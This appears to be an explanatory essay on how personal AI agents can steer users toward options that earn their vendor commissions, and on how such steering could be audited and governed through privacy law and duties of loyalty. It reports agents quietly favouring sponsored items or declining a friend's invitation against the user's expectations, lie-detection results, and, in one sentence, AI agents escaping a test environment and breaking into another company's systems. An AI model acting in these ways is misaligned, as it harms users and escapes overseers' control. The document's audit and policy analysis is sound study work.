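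After people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had planned to keep it. The book was the same, and they had learned only why the chatbot recommended it. Some may have reacted out of annoyance. Most people stood by their choice, which suggests either that the book suited them or, as research on choice blindness would predict, that people tend to defend what they believe they chose.

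These results show what models can do when instructed to persuade, but not what instructions vendors give them. Showing sponsored books first had little effect when people made the final choice themselves, but Joan's situation is different. If an agent buys the first acceptable item without asking, the order determines the purchase.

### The case for the vendors

The vendors' best argument is that many customers pay for the agent directly. A company that earns a monthly subscription from Joan loses more if she leaves than it gains from one hotel commission, so it has good reason to serve her well. Merchant fees and adverts can also fund agents for people on low incomes who could not otherwise afford them. And if every hotel paid the same fee per booking, the vendor would have no reason to prefer one over another, though it would still gain from Joan making the trip.

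Subscriptions protect Joan only if she notices that something is wrong, and most of the readers in the book experiments did not notice. A company can also take commissions on top of subscription fees. Even a vendor that earns only subscription fees benefits when she keeps depending on the agent, and might be quick to infer that she would really like to delegate more.

Concern for their reputation also restrains vendors to some extent. The people who gave up their books after learning about the sponsorship show how a scandal could damage a vendor, and the effect was larger for chatbots than for search. A single journalist with access to the instructions could reveal a policy that millions of users had missed. Maier and colleagues add that markets will respond, as they did with comparison sites when airfares became confusing. If a comparison costs a fraction of a cent, they argue, no assistant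 can charge much extra for long. This is persuasive for flights but less so for claims about what Joan would want on reflection, because a rival service would need years of her messages to offer a second opinion. Maier and colleagues also accept that comparison does not protect the borrower in financial distress.

The sponsored item was the best one in 16 of the 40 cases in Li's experiment, and in all 16 the shopper got it even when the question was slanted. A rule against recommending anything that pays the vendor would have made those shoppers worse off. Li also tried a cautious safeguard, which approved a recommendation only if it could not be much worse than the alternatives under any weights that fitted the shopper's answer. After targeted questions, it approved only 4 of the 16 good sponsored recommendations. Asking a neutral question solved the problem, whether it followed the targeted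 question or replaced it.

Li's mild incentive also had no effect, which suggests that a model can be told that its vendor profits and still ask fair questions. The flight experiments, where gentle encouragement had a large effect, seem to conflict with this result, but the tasks differed. The booking assistants were instructed to favour certain airlines and made the recommendation themselves, while Li's model was told to stay helpful and only chose a question. Li's model was also newer. Neither result establishes how a commercial incentive affects a personal agent that has worked for someone for a year.

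An expensive suggestion can also be good advice. Joan may sleep badly in cheap hotels and forget this each time she books one. An agent that never questioned her budget would be less useful to her. Whatever a legal duty of loyalty might require of the vendor, she needs some way to tell such advice from a sales technique.

### Telling honest inference from steering

The most direct evidence comes from changing only which hotel pays the commission. Joan's wishes do not depend on that, so the agent's account of them should not either. Suppose someone reruns her request with the commission moved to the hotel beside the station. If the agent still recommends the quiet street because she needs sleep, its inference may be wrong, but the commission probably didn't produce it. If the agent now concludes that she really values convenience, the commission produced that conclusion.

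The replay has to cover the whole process, starting before the assistant chooses its question. In Li's experiment, the recommender was not given the sponsor's identity, so replaying the recommendation alone would not have revealed the sponsor's influence. The replay should also include a run with no payment. Comparing only a 1% commission with a 20% one would have missed the effect of payment on GPT-3.5, because the amount barely changed its behavior.

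Auditors can detect steering across many users that they could not detect in a single case. An agent that honestly looks for people's deeper wishes should sometimes conclude that they want the cheaper room or would rather not travel. Suppose an agent departs from users' stated wishes 100 times, and 90 of these departures earn the vendor more. The agent could be steering users, or people who set low budgets may often regret them. Auditors can test this by replaying the same cases without commissions. If the number falls to 55, steering accounts for the other 35. If it stays near 90, the vendor has a good defence.

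An auditor can also compare how much evidence the agent requires for conclusions that profit the vendor and for those that don't. If three postponed meetings are enough to conclude that Joan wants a more expensive hotel, three worried messages about her bank balance should be enough to suggest a cheaper one. An agent that accepts weaker evidence for the profitable conclusions is biased, even if it can support each conclusion with a quotation from Joan.

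The timing of an inference matters too. If the agent recorded in January that street noise keeps Joan awake, and learned only in June which hotels pay commission, the commission on this booking cannot have produced that entry. The commission could still have affected which of her recorded preferences the agent acted on. An agent could reduce this risk by writing down what matters for a decision before it receives any information about payment, much as Cahyono's models listed the essential points before they received the user's preferences.

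The agent can also ask Joan, provided she knows about the money. It could tell her that the quiet hotel pays a commission, show her the hotel by the station, and let her choose. Her answer would be better evidence than her silence, though the book experiments suggest that some people will reject a good option out of annoyance and others will defend a poor one.

None of these comparisons is straightforward if the vendor's incentive has shaped the model's weights. If the vendor trained the agent on which suggestions led to purchases, the agent might have learned to infer that anyone who mentions being tired needs a better hotel. Removing the commission from Joan's request would then change nothing, because the agent would make the same inference without it. The right comparison would be with a model trained without the sales data, and only the vendor could build one.

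## What outside auditors can test

A vendor could run most of these comparisons on its own agent, but users would have little reason to trust the results. An outside auditor would be more credible, but what they can test depends on the access the vendor gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations and the ability to train it further, and grey-box access lies in between. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

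For a personal agent, these kinds of access support four main methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Invented users with made-up messages and calendars | The agent's replies, actions and visible memory entries | Whether the agent understands real people |
| Donated data | Real users' exported histories and memory entries | What the agent stored, and whether the history supports it | What the agent would have done if one thing had been different |
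| Counterfactual replay with the vendor's configuration | A saved case, run again with one factor changed | How often the decision changes | Whether either decision was right for the user |
| Inspection | Instructions, weights and training records | What the vendor told the agent to do and what it trained the agent on | How much any of this affected one decision, unless the auditor also runs a replay |

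### Test accounts and donated data

An auditor could test Joan's agent without the vendor's help by opening an account for an invented woman who goes to late dinners and postpones the next day's meetings. A second account could be identical except that a train strike explains the postponements. If the agent tells both women that late dinners wear them out, it has ignored the strike. The auditor knows every fact about these women, having invented them, and nobody's privacy is at risk. But the auditor also invented their deeper wishes, so the test cannot show how well the agent predicts those of real people. An agent with a week of invented messages may also behave differently from one with years of real ones.

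In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited AI shopping advice from outside (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They asked 117 product questions that real people had typed into chatbots, repeating each one three times through each of five routes. Three routes were consumer products: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows with its search results). The other two were the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, which software developers use to send requests to a model. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses.

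When ChatGPT recommended a product, it stated a preference in the first person ("my pick would be") 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. But two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 18% of their products on average, about the same overlap as between ChatGPT and AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the team counted different names for the same phone as different products.

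Auditors who replay a request need many runs, because the agent's answer can change from one run to the next. Suppose an agent picks the quiet hotel half the time, whether or not the hotel pays a commission. If an auditor runs the request once with the commission and once without, the two answers will differ half the time by chance alone. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the auditor would need about 400 runs of each version.

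The APIs are easier to test in bulk, but they were a poor substitute for the products people use. When the team sent the same question to ChatGPT and its API almost simultaneously, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they cited. Two answers from ChatGPT itself shared 26%, so chance variation doesn't explain the whole difference. Gemini showed a similar gap (15% against 30%). The team could not confirm that each product and its API used the same model, so the cause is unclear, but an auditor who tested only the API could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the product.

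The audit also shows how little an outsider can see. Through the API, ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, but the answer cited only about three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell which pages had influenced the recommendation. They also used logged-out sessions with no history, so they measured what the chatbots recommend to a stranger. Testing Joan's complaint, which is about an agent that knows her, would require accounts with user history.

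Donated data lets auditors check an agent's model against a person's real history. The study of donated ChatGPT memories, for example, could compare entries with what people had typed. But donors are self-selected, and they can share only what the vendor lets them export, which excludes anything the agent inferred but didn't record.

### TourMart, step by step

Neither method lets an auditor change who pays the vendor, which is what the hotel case requires. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes a replay for chatbots that sell travel packages. It keeps the traveller and the package the same and changes the message recommending the package:

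1. Software generates a small market of hotels, flights and simulated travellers, each with a budget and a minimum benefit they expect from a trip.
2. A language model that has been told to maximise the platform's commission chooses a package for a traveller and writes a message recommending it.
3. A template produces a plain message about the same package, with only the price, the commission rate and any extras.
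4. A second language model plays the traveller, reads both messages and scores each for fit, trust, risk and urgency.
5. A fixed rule turns each set of scores into a decision to accept or reject.
6. The result is the acceptance rate after the sales message minus the rate after the plain one.

Under the rule, the traveller accepts if

(value − price) + budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) ≥ minimum benefit

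Liu also caps a message's effect at 5% of the budget, though no message reached the cap. Liu has the traveller reject any package that is very poor value.

Suppose a traveller with a budget of $1,000 wants a package worth at least $50 more than it costs, and this one is worth $30 more. The plain message scores 0.9 for trust and zero for everything else, which adds $13.50 to the $30. The total is $43.50, so he rejects the package. The sales message has the same trust score but also scores 0.5 for fit, which adds another $15. That brings the total to $58.50, so he accepts the same package.

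Liu ran 143 pairs of messages past two different simulated readers.

| Simulated reader | Accepted after plain message | Accepted after sales message | Difference | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 48.95% | 56.64% | 7.69 points | 12 | 1 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 60.84% | 64.34% | 3.50 points | 5 | 0 |

The Qwen result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The Llama result did not pass the test Liu had chosen in advance (p = 0.0625), because five switches are too few to pass it even when they all go the same way. Liu later added a larger sample of 270 pairs, which gave a difference of 2.96 points (p = 0.008).

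Liu suggests that a company's compliance report could quote the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions. Liu tested only packages close to the point where a traveller would change his mind, though a reader would probably assume the figure described ordinary sessions. The effect would be smaller among all travellers, including those who would accept or reject the package whatever the message said. Liu accepts that the figures are not evidence about real customers, since language models played the travellers.

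The size of the effect also depends on a rule that Liu made up. Tripling the weight of the message and doubling the cap raised the Qwen figure to 10.49 points. Pairing the same data another way gives 409 pairs and different effects. The model that wrote the sales messages refused or hedged in 55.9% of cases, well above the 20% allowed by Liu's own quality check.

A more basic problem is that the two messages differ in much more than the commission. One is a sales pitch, while the other is a bare list of facts that also discloses the commission rate. Liu acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate persuasion. In a stricter replay, the same model would write both messages and be told about the commission for only one of them. Because both messages recommend the same package, TourMart also cannot detect steering in the choice of package, which is the step where Joan's agent picked the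 $190 hotel.

Still, the basic design would work for Joan's case if the auditor could start earlier. They would need her saved messages and memory entries, the agent's instructions, the hotels it could have found, the commission each one paid, and the version of the model that ran that day. They could then move the commission to another hotel and rerun the whole request several hundred times. Joan could supply her messages, but only the vendor has the rest.

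### When outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess where it fails. They also cannot test its parts separately, so in Joan's case they could not tell whether the refusal came from a memory entry, the vendor's instructions or the model itself. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

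*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It argues that these audits show how a system would really behave, work regardless of what is inside the system, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because this one defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have and leaves open when more is necessary.

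In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when more access helps auditors. They trained small networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. This makes sense, because the outputs already contain the averages. Commercial steering across many users is also a difference between two averages, so an auditor who can switch the commission on and off may need more runs rather than access to the weights.

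In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query. Auditors who saw only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to internal values raised the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69. The same risk arises when a vendor runs replays on an auditor's behalf, since the vendor could hand over results from a more flattering case.

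The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. With only the models' outputs, the auditors averaged an AUC of 0.90 from 3,000 conversations. With one layer of activations, they averaged 0.92 from 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000. However, auditors with full access and the most data scored only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on. A detector trained on models told to lie might therefore miss an agent that gives Joan a convenient reason for the expensive hotel, especially if the agent has come to treat that reason as true.

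Auditors could tell at once from the agent's instructions whether the vendor had told it to protect users' rest. Training records could show whether the vendor had trained it on sales data. A replay without the commission would not reveal the influence of that data. More generally, Casper and colleagues note that such records let auditors trace a problem to the data or decision that caused it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to leading AI systems is often limited to API queries and depends on the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that nobody sees everything, because internal teams have the deepest technical access while outside researchers and users notice problems that controlled tests miss. Access may widen somewhat in Europe, where the European Commission placed ChatGPT under its strictest rules for search engines in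 August 2026. Those rules include independent audits and data access for researchers.

Outside auditors may get little more access even after a serious incident. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

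### Dividing the work between people and AI

Hundreds of replays produce more output than a few people can read, so auditors will want AI to help. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied how to divide the work. In their system, AI suggests test messages, flags possible failures and drafts reports, while people decide which messages to send, which flagged failures are real and what to submit.

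In one study, 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of work, each spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping assistant with AI help and 12 minutes without it. The average share of test messages that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Students also tried a wider range of approaches with help, although some said the AI's suggestions had narrowed their thinking. About half the students found no failures in either condition.

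The AI's help was less obviously useful for judging what the students had found. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. When it flagged one, the student's label for the type of failure matched the AI's 96% of the time. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, and one admitted to not having thought much about the reports. More experienced auditors might be more critical, but they would also have more reports to review.

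These results suggest letting AI invent the test users and run the replays, while people judge at least a sample of the cases before they see the AI's verdict. Human judgment matters more for personal agents than for most systems because whether "she needs a quiet evening" is a fair inference depends on a great deal about Joan, while a false battery claim is false no matter who asked. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what an audit had covered, whether they could reproduce each failure, and how well the auditing AI performed. It is also unclear whether AI reviewers can judge an agent more capable than themselves.

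### Checking one person's model without exposing her

To judge whether the agent was right about Joan, a reviewer would have to read her messages and calendar, whereas testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't require reading anyone's private records. The reviewer would probably also learn about Joan's health, her money and her friends' quarrels. Her friends have not agreed to this, even if she has. There are at least four ways to limit the intrusion, and each weakens the audit differently.

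One option is to review only users who consent. The auditor reads their records and then interviews them, which can reveal things the agent never knew, such as why Joan moved her meetings. This is the best way to measure how often the agent's inferences about people are wrong. But people who let a stranger read their messages are unlikely to be typical, so if 2% of users volunteer, the auditor can still only guess the error rate for the other 98%. The auditor would also have to remove or disguise anything other people had written in the records.

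Secure computing environments protect the data from leaks. Casper and colleagues discuss secure research facilities and a form of access that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. They propose these arrangements mainly to protect companies' secrets, but the same methods could protect users. The auditor would work on machines that hold Joan's records and take away only approved results, but he would still have read about her private life. If the vendor approves the results, it could also withhold those that embarrass it, along with those that contain personal information.

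With aggregate statistics, nobody has to read the principal's messages. Suppose an auditor has the vendor replay 10,000 hotel bookings inside its own systems, with and without commissions, and report only the totals. If the commissions move 600 bookings to hotels that pay commission and 100 away from them, the net effect is 500 bookings, or 5 percentage points. Random variation alone would have moved roughly equal numbers in each direction. The totals don't show whether any particular guest was better off in the more expensive room, and the auditor still needs a way to confirm that the vendor ran the cases it claims.

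The remaining option is a second agent that the principal chooses, ideally from another vendor. Every week, Joan could give it her messages and the first agent's log and ask where it would have decided differently. No human reviewer would see her data. But she would have to trust another company with her private life, and that company may also earn commissions or want her to switch. The second agent would also see only what the first one disclosed. If the two run on similar models, they may make the same mistake about her, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than their disagreement. If they disagree about what she would want on reflection, she still has to decide which is right.

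Aggregate replays are probably enough to detect commercial steering, and they intrude the least. They cannot show whether agents understand people, so an auditor would also need to interview a modest number of volunteers, preferably in a secure environment. A second agent is more useful to Joan than to the public, because it can find problems in her case that averages would not reveal.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

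In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for the auditors to finish. The listed commitments concern model safety and include nothing about how agents model their users.

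A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and have sought significant control over what reviewers publish, although both had publicly promised reviewers editorial independence. The companies were reasonably concerned that reviewers working inside them could carry trade secrets to rivals. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. For a personal agent, that overlap would probably include the commission rates and the instructions about shopping.

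The companies dispute part of this account. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that reviewers it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as the first reviewer to work inside the company. Anthropic pays Faculty, but has said that this is not how it should work.

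Public auditors would not depend on the vendor's fees, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Many users would also be uneasy about a government body reading their personal agent's records, whatever its purpose. Auditors who are independent of both companies and governments can still face criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI.

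Since everyone has some interest or outlook, it may help to divide the audit decisions that a vendor now makes alone among several parties. Vendors could pay into a common fund based on how many users they have, and a body that includes users' representatives could appoint the auditors for fixed terms. The auditor would choose which cases to replay and could publish the results without approval, while an independent referee would settle disputes over trade secrets and personal data. The vendor would still have to provide access. If it refused, the auditor could publish a list of the questions left untested, so that readers would not assume the audit had cleared the agent on those questions.

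## Legal rights to see and dispute inferences, and duties of loyalty

An auditor may show that an agent misjudges one user in ten, but that finding does not require anyone to answer Joan about Thursday. To contest the refusal, she needs a rule that requires the vendor to respond. Privacy law gives her fairly strong rights to see what the vendor has concluded about her and weaker rights to dispute it. Duties of loyalty would govern how the vendor may use those conclusions, but in most cases the companies that run personal agents do not yet owe such a duty.

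### Seeing the inference

Suppose Joan lives in the European Union. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask for a copy of her personal data from any company that decides why and how to use it. The company normally has a month to reply. Her messages count as her personal data, but it is less clear whether the agent's conclusions about her do.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself the applicant's personal data. It took a broader view in 2017, when Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Like an examiner's comment, an agent's memory entry saying that late dinners wear Joan out is an opinion about someone, drawn from evidence.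 Joan therefore has a good argument that she is entitled to see the entry.

A principal's rights over her agent's inferences about her are still weaker than her rights over her own messages. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data because a company can more easily invoke trade secrets and other interests against a person's rights to know about, correct or delete them. The right to a copy of her data also does little about a conclusion that existed only in the network's activations and was never stored.

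Joan's friend can use Article 15 too, although he has no account with the vendor. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so Joan may keep notes on her friends, but it still applies to companies that provide the tools for keeping them. The vendor could withhold material that would expose Joan's private remarks about her friend.

### Getting an explanation

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated his credit too low. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet can't just hand over an algorithm, but must describe the procedure it actually applied so that he can understand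 which of his data it used and how. The Court suggested that telling him how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

For Joan, such an explanation might be that the agent would have accepted the invitation if she had postponed one meeting instead of three. To learn this, the vendor would have to run something like a counterfactual replay. It could not refuse to explain simply by calling its commission rates a trade secret. It would have to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much Joan could see.

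However, this right covers only the decisions described in Article 22, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People have a right not to be subject to these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. This is the closest the GDPR comes to the kind of contesting Joan needs.

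One declined dinner almost certainly falls below Article 22's threshold. A hotel that cost $40 too much probably does too, although the Austrian case shows that small sums can meet it. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, but a personal agent affects someone's life mainly through many small decisions. If Joan's agent turned down 200 invitations over five years, she could lose most of her friends without any single refusal meeting the threshold.

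The threshold is easier to meet when someone else relies on the agent's view of Joan. In 2023 the Court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it. If Joan's agent described her to a landlord as forgetful with bills and the landlord rejected her mainly for that reason, she could argue that the description counted as an automated decision.

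### Can a prediction be inaccurate?

Article 16 lets people demand correction of inaccurate data. In Nowak, the Court said that whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. An exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew, so wrong answers in it are not inaccurate data. The data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two scripts, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought.

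Applied literally, this would not help Joan much, because "The agent predicts that she would prefer to rest" is an accurate record as long as the agent did predict it. She could reply that the entry's purpose is to help the agent serve her, so an entry that misdescribes her is inaccurate for that purpose. This argument seems reasonable for "late dinners wear her out", which evidence can support or undermine. It is much harder to use against a claim about what she would want on reflection, because there is no agreed fact to compare it with. The GDPR makes companies responsible for showing that their data is accurate, so Joan could at least argue that the vendor should have to prove its claim. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this for a prediction.

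She has two weaker options, neither of which requires the agent to change its prediction. She can correct the facts behind the prediction, such as a wrong meeting time, and she can ask the vendor to complete its data with a statement of her own, such as that she moved the meetings because of a train strike.

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Court has created this gap by treating data protection law as a check on a decision's inputs, not on whether the evaluation is right. Someone who disagrees with an evaluation has to use the law of the relevant sector. Nowak could use the exam board's appeal procedure, but no such procedure exists for dinner invitations.

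They propose a new right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, and also predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such inferences, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
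3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge any inference that remained unreasonable.

Joan's vendor might satisfy the first two steps by pointing out that she connected her calendar so the agent could plan her time. The third would be difficult because the vendor has almost no verified reflective preferences to test the agent's predictions against. A strict version of the right would therefore stop agents from acting on such predictions in important matters, though they could still make suggestions based on them.

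There are serious objections to this right. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that it would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Personal agents also draw inferences constantly, so a vendor could justify types of inference but not each one. And people do not normally have a right to control what others think of them. Joan's friend may privately think she is overworked without having to justify it. The case for regulating Joan's agent is stronger because it acts in her name, but this is a reason to regulate how it uses its inferences more strictly than the inferences themselves.

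### The rules under revision

These European rights may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, warned that people would be able to request their data only for data protection purposes.

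The second change could matter a good deal to Joan. If she wanted her agent's records to get her money back for the hotel, the vendor could object that this was a consumer dispute. Under present law, the Court has held that a patient is entitled to a free copy of his medical records even when he wants them for a claim against his dentist.

The national governments have since moved away from parts of the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The negotiating position they agreed on in October 2026 keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also want to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that companies could rely on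 their "legitimate interest" to do so, and people would have a right to object. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once it has its own position, which is expected in February 2027. The campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 privacy amendments tabled by members, so the outcome is hard to predict.

### California

California's privacy law is more explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour or attitudes. This describes a preference model well. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them itself, though the business does not have to reveal the algorithm that produced them.

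If Joan lived in California, she could therefore demand to see the entry about late dinners without relying on a case about an accountancy exam. Changing the entry would be harder. She has a right to correct inaccurate information, but the vendor may refuse if it decides, after considering all the circumstances, that the information is more likely than not accurate. When the information is a claim about her reflective preferences, the vendor would be judging its own prediction. Her right to deletion covers information the vendor collected from her, which arguably excludes conclusions it reached itself.

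California has also adopted rules on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so they would not apply to a dinner or hotel booking either.

### What a human agent would owe her

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has dealt with such complaints for centuries. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare it with the way developers train AI agents. They start with a shared problem, that nobody can spell out every instruction in advance. If someone tells a human agent to send a document overnight for at most $100, the agent can choose the courier. This implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. But an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

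This test suits Joan better than anything in privacy law. The only question would be whether an assistant with permission to answer her invitations could reasonably have thought that this included turning down a close friend she nearly always says yes to. Most people would expect the assistant to check with her first. Joan would not have to prove what she would want on reflection, or show that one dinner was legally significant.

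Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires everything the agent does in that role to be for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for under $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's vendor has a deal with that seller. The agent looks helpful and harmless by the usual standards of AI training, since the shopper got what she asked for within her budget, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

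The vendor can cause such a purchase with one line in its hidden instructions. Riedl and Desai point out that, in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the platform's and developer's instructions took priority over the user's. The Spec gave, as an example of acceptable behaviour, an assistant declining to discuss a competitor's product. This is fair when the assistant works for the seller, as a shop's chatbot does, but it would be disloyal in an agent that the shopper believes is working for her.

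In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, the agent picks the more expensive seller because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training has taught it to value. Nobody paid for this choice, but Riedl and Desai still treat it as a loyalty problem because the developer's values have made the principal pay more without her agreement. An agent that declines dinner invitations because its developer believes in rest is open to the same criticism.

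They also want agents to tell other people whom they represent. Agency law encourages this because a seller needs to know who will pay. Joan's friend had a different reason to want to know. If he had realised that software wrote the refusal, he might have asked her directly.

Riedl and Desai hope that companies will voluntarily train agents to be loyal, and note that courts have treated firms such as eBay more favourably for adopting good practices early. They also expect ordinary safeguards to catch many mistakes, since a card company can often reverse an unwanted purchase. But a disloyal purchase looks like a normal one, so the principal would have no reason to ask for a refund. Card companies also can't reverse an agent's other decisions, such as turning down a dinner.

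### Why the duty does not already apply

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, explain why Joan could not simply sue under agency law. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and software has no money to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the vendor, because agency law requires a principal to have direct control over her agent's actions. *Designing Loyalty* concludes that legislators or regulators would have to create that duty.

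Before personal agents existed, the legal scholar Jack Balkin made a broader proposal of this kind. He argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" that owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do to patients and clients. Like patients, users have to reveal a lot to a party that knows far more than they do, and they cannot easily check what it does with the information.

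In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known criticism of imposing a duty of loyalty to users. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that earns its money by influencing users cannot be loyal to both. They also warned that a vague duty might make such businesses look respectable and distract legislators from breaking them up or banning their worst practices. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while pursuing profits, so a new legal duty to users would take priority. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that healthcare and finance firms already manage such conflicts. Balkin seems to have the better argument about conflicting duties, although a duty to users would still need enforcing. Khan and Pozen's criticism also applies less to an agent funded by subscriptions than to one funded by advertising.

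Disputes about someone's deeper wishes raise a different problem. Genasci Smith and colleagues define loyalty as acting in the user's best interests, but Joan's agent could claim that it did this by declining the dinner. A duty written in those terms might therefore give the vendor a legal defence. To protect Joan, the duty would also have to bind the agent to what she has said or would reasonably expect.

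Their more specific rules are safer. Vendors would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users towards partners in ways that materially harm the users, and use data only to carry out the user's instructions unless she consents to other uses. High-stakes actions would need her approval. They do not think disclosure is enough, because a user who never sees the options the agent rejected cannot judge how much a commission affected its choice. Private lawsuits would not be enough either, since users rarely notice disloyalty and each of them loses little.

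### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill comes close to combining these protections. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026 and that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would let people use an agent of their choice on large online platforms if the agent's vendor had registered with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

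The June draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act in ways "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". The last rule would let Joan complain about the refusal without first proving what her true interests are. Vendors could not avoid these duties through their terms of service or user consent. Users could complain to the FTC, which would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. This would help with harms that are small for each person but affect many people.

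The draft also requires agents to keep records of their actions and show them to users on request. It does not mention the inferences behind those actions, so Joan would learn that the agent had declined but not why. The bill might not cover her if her friend's invitation came through a small service, because it concerns platforms with more than 50 million US customers.

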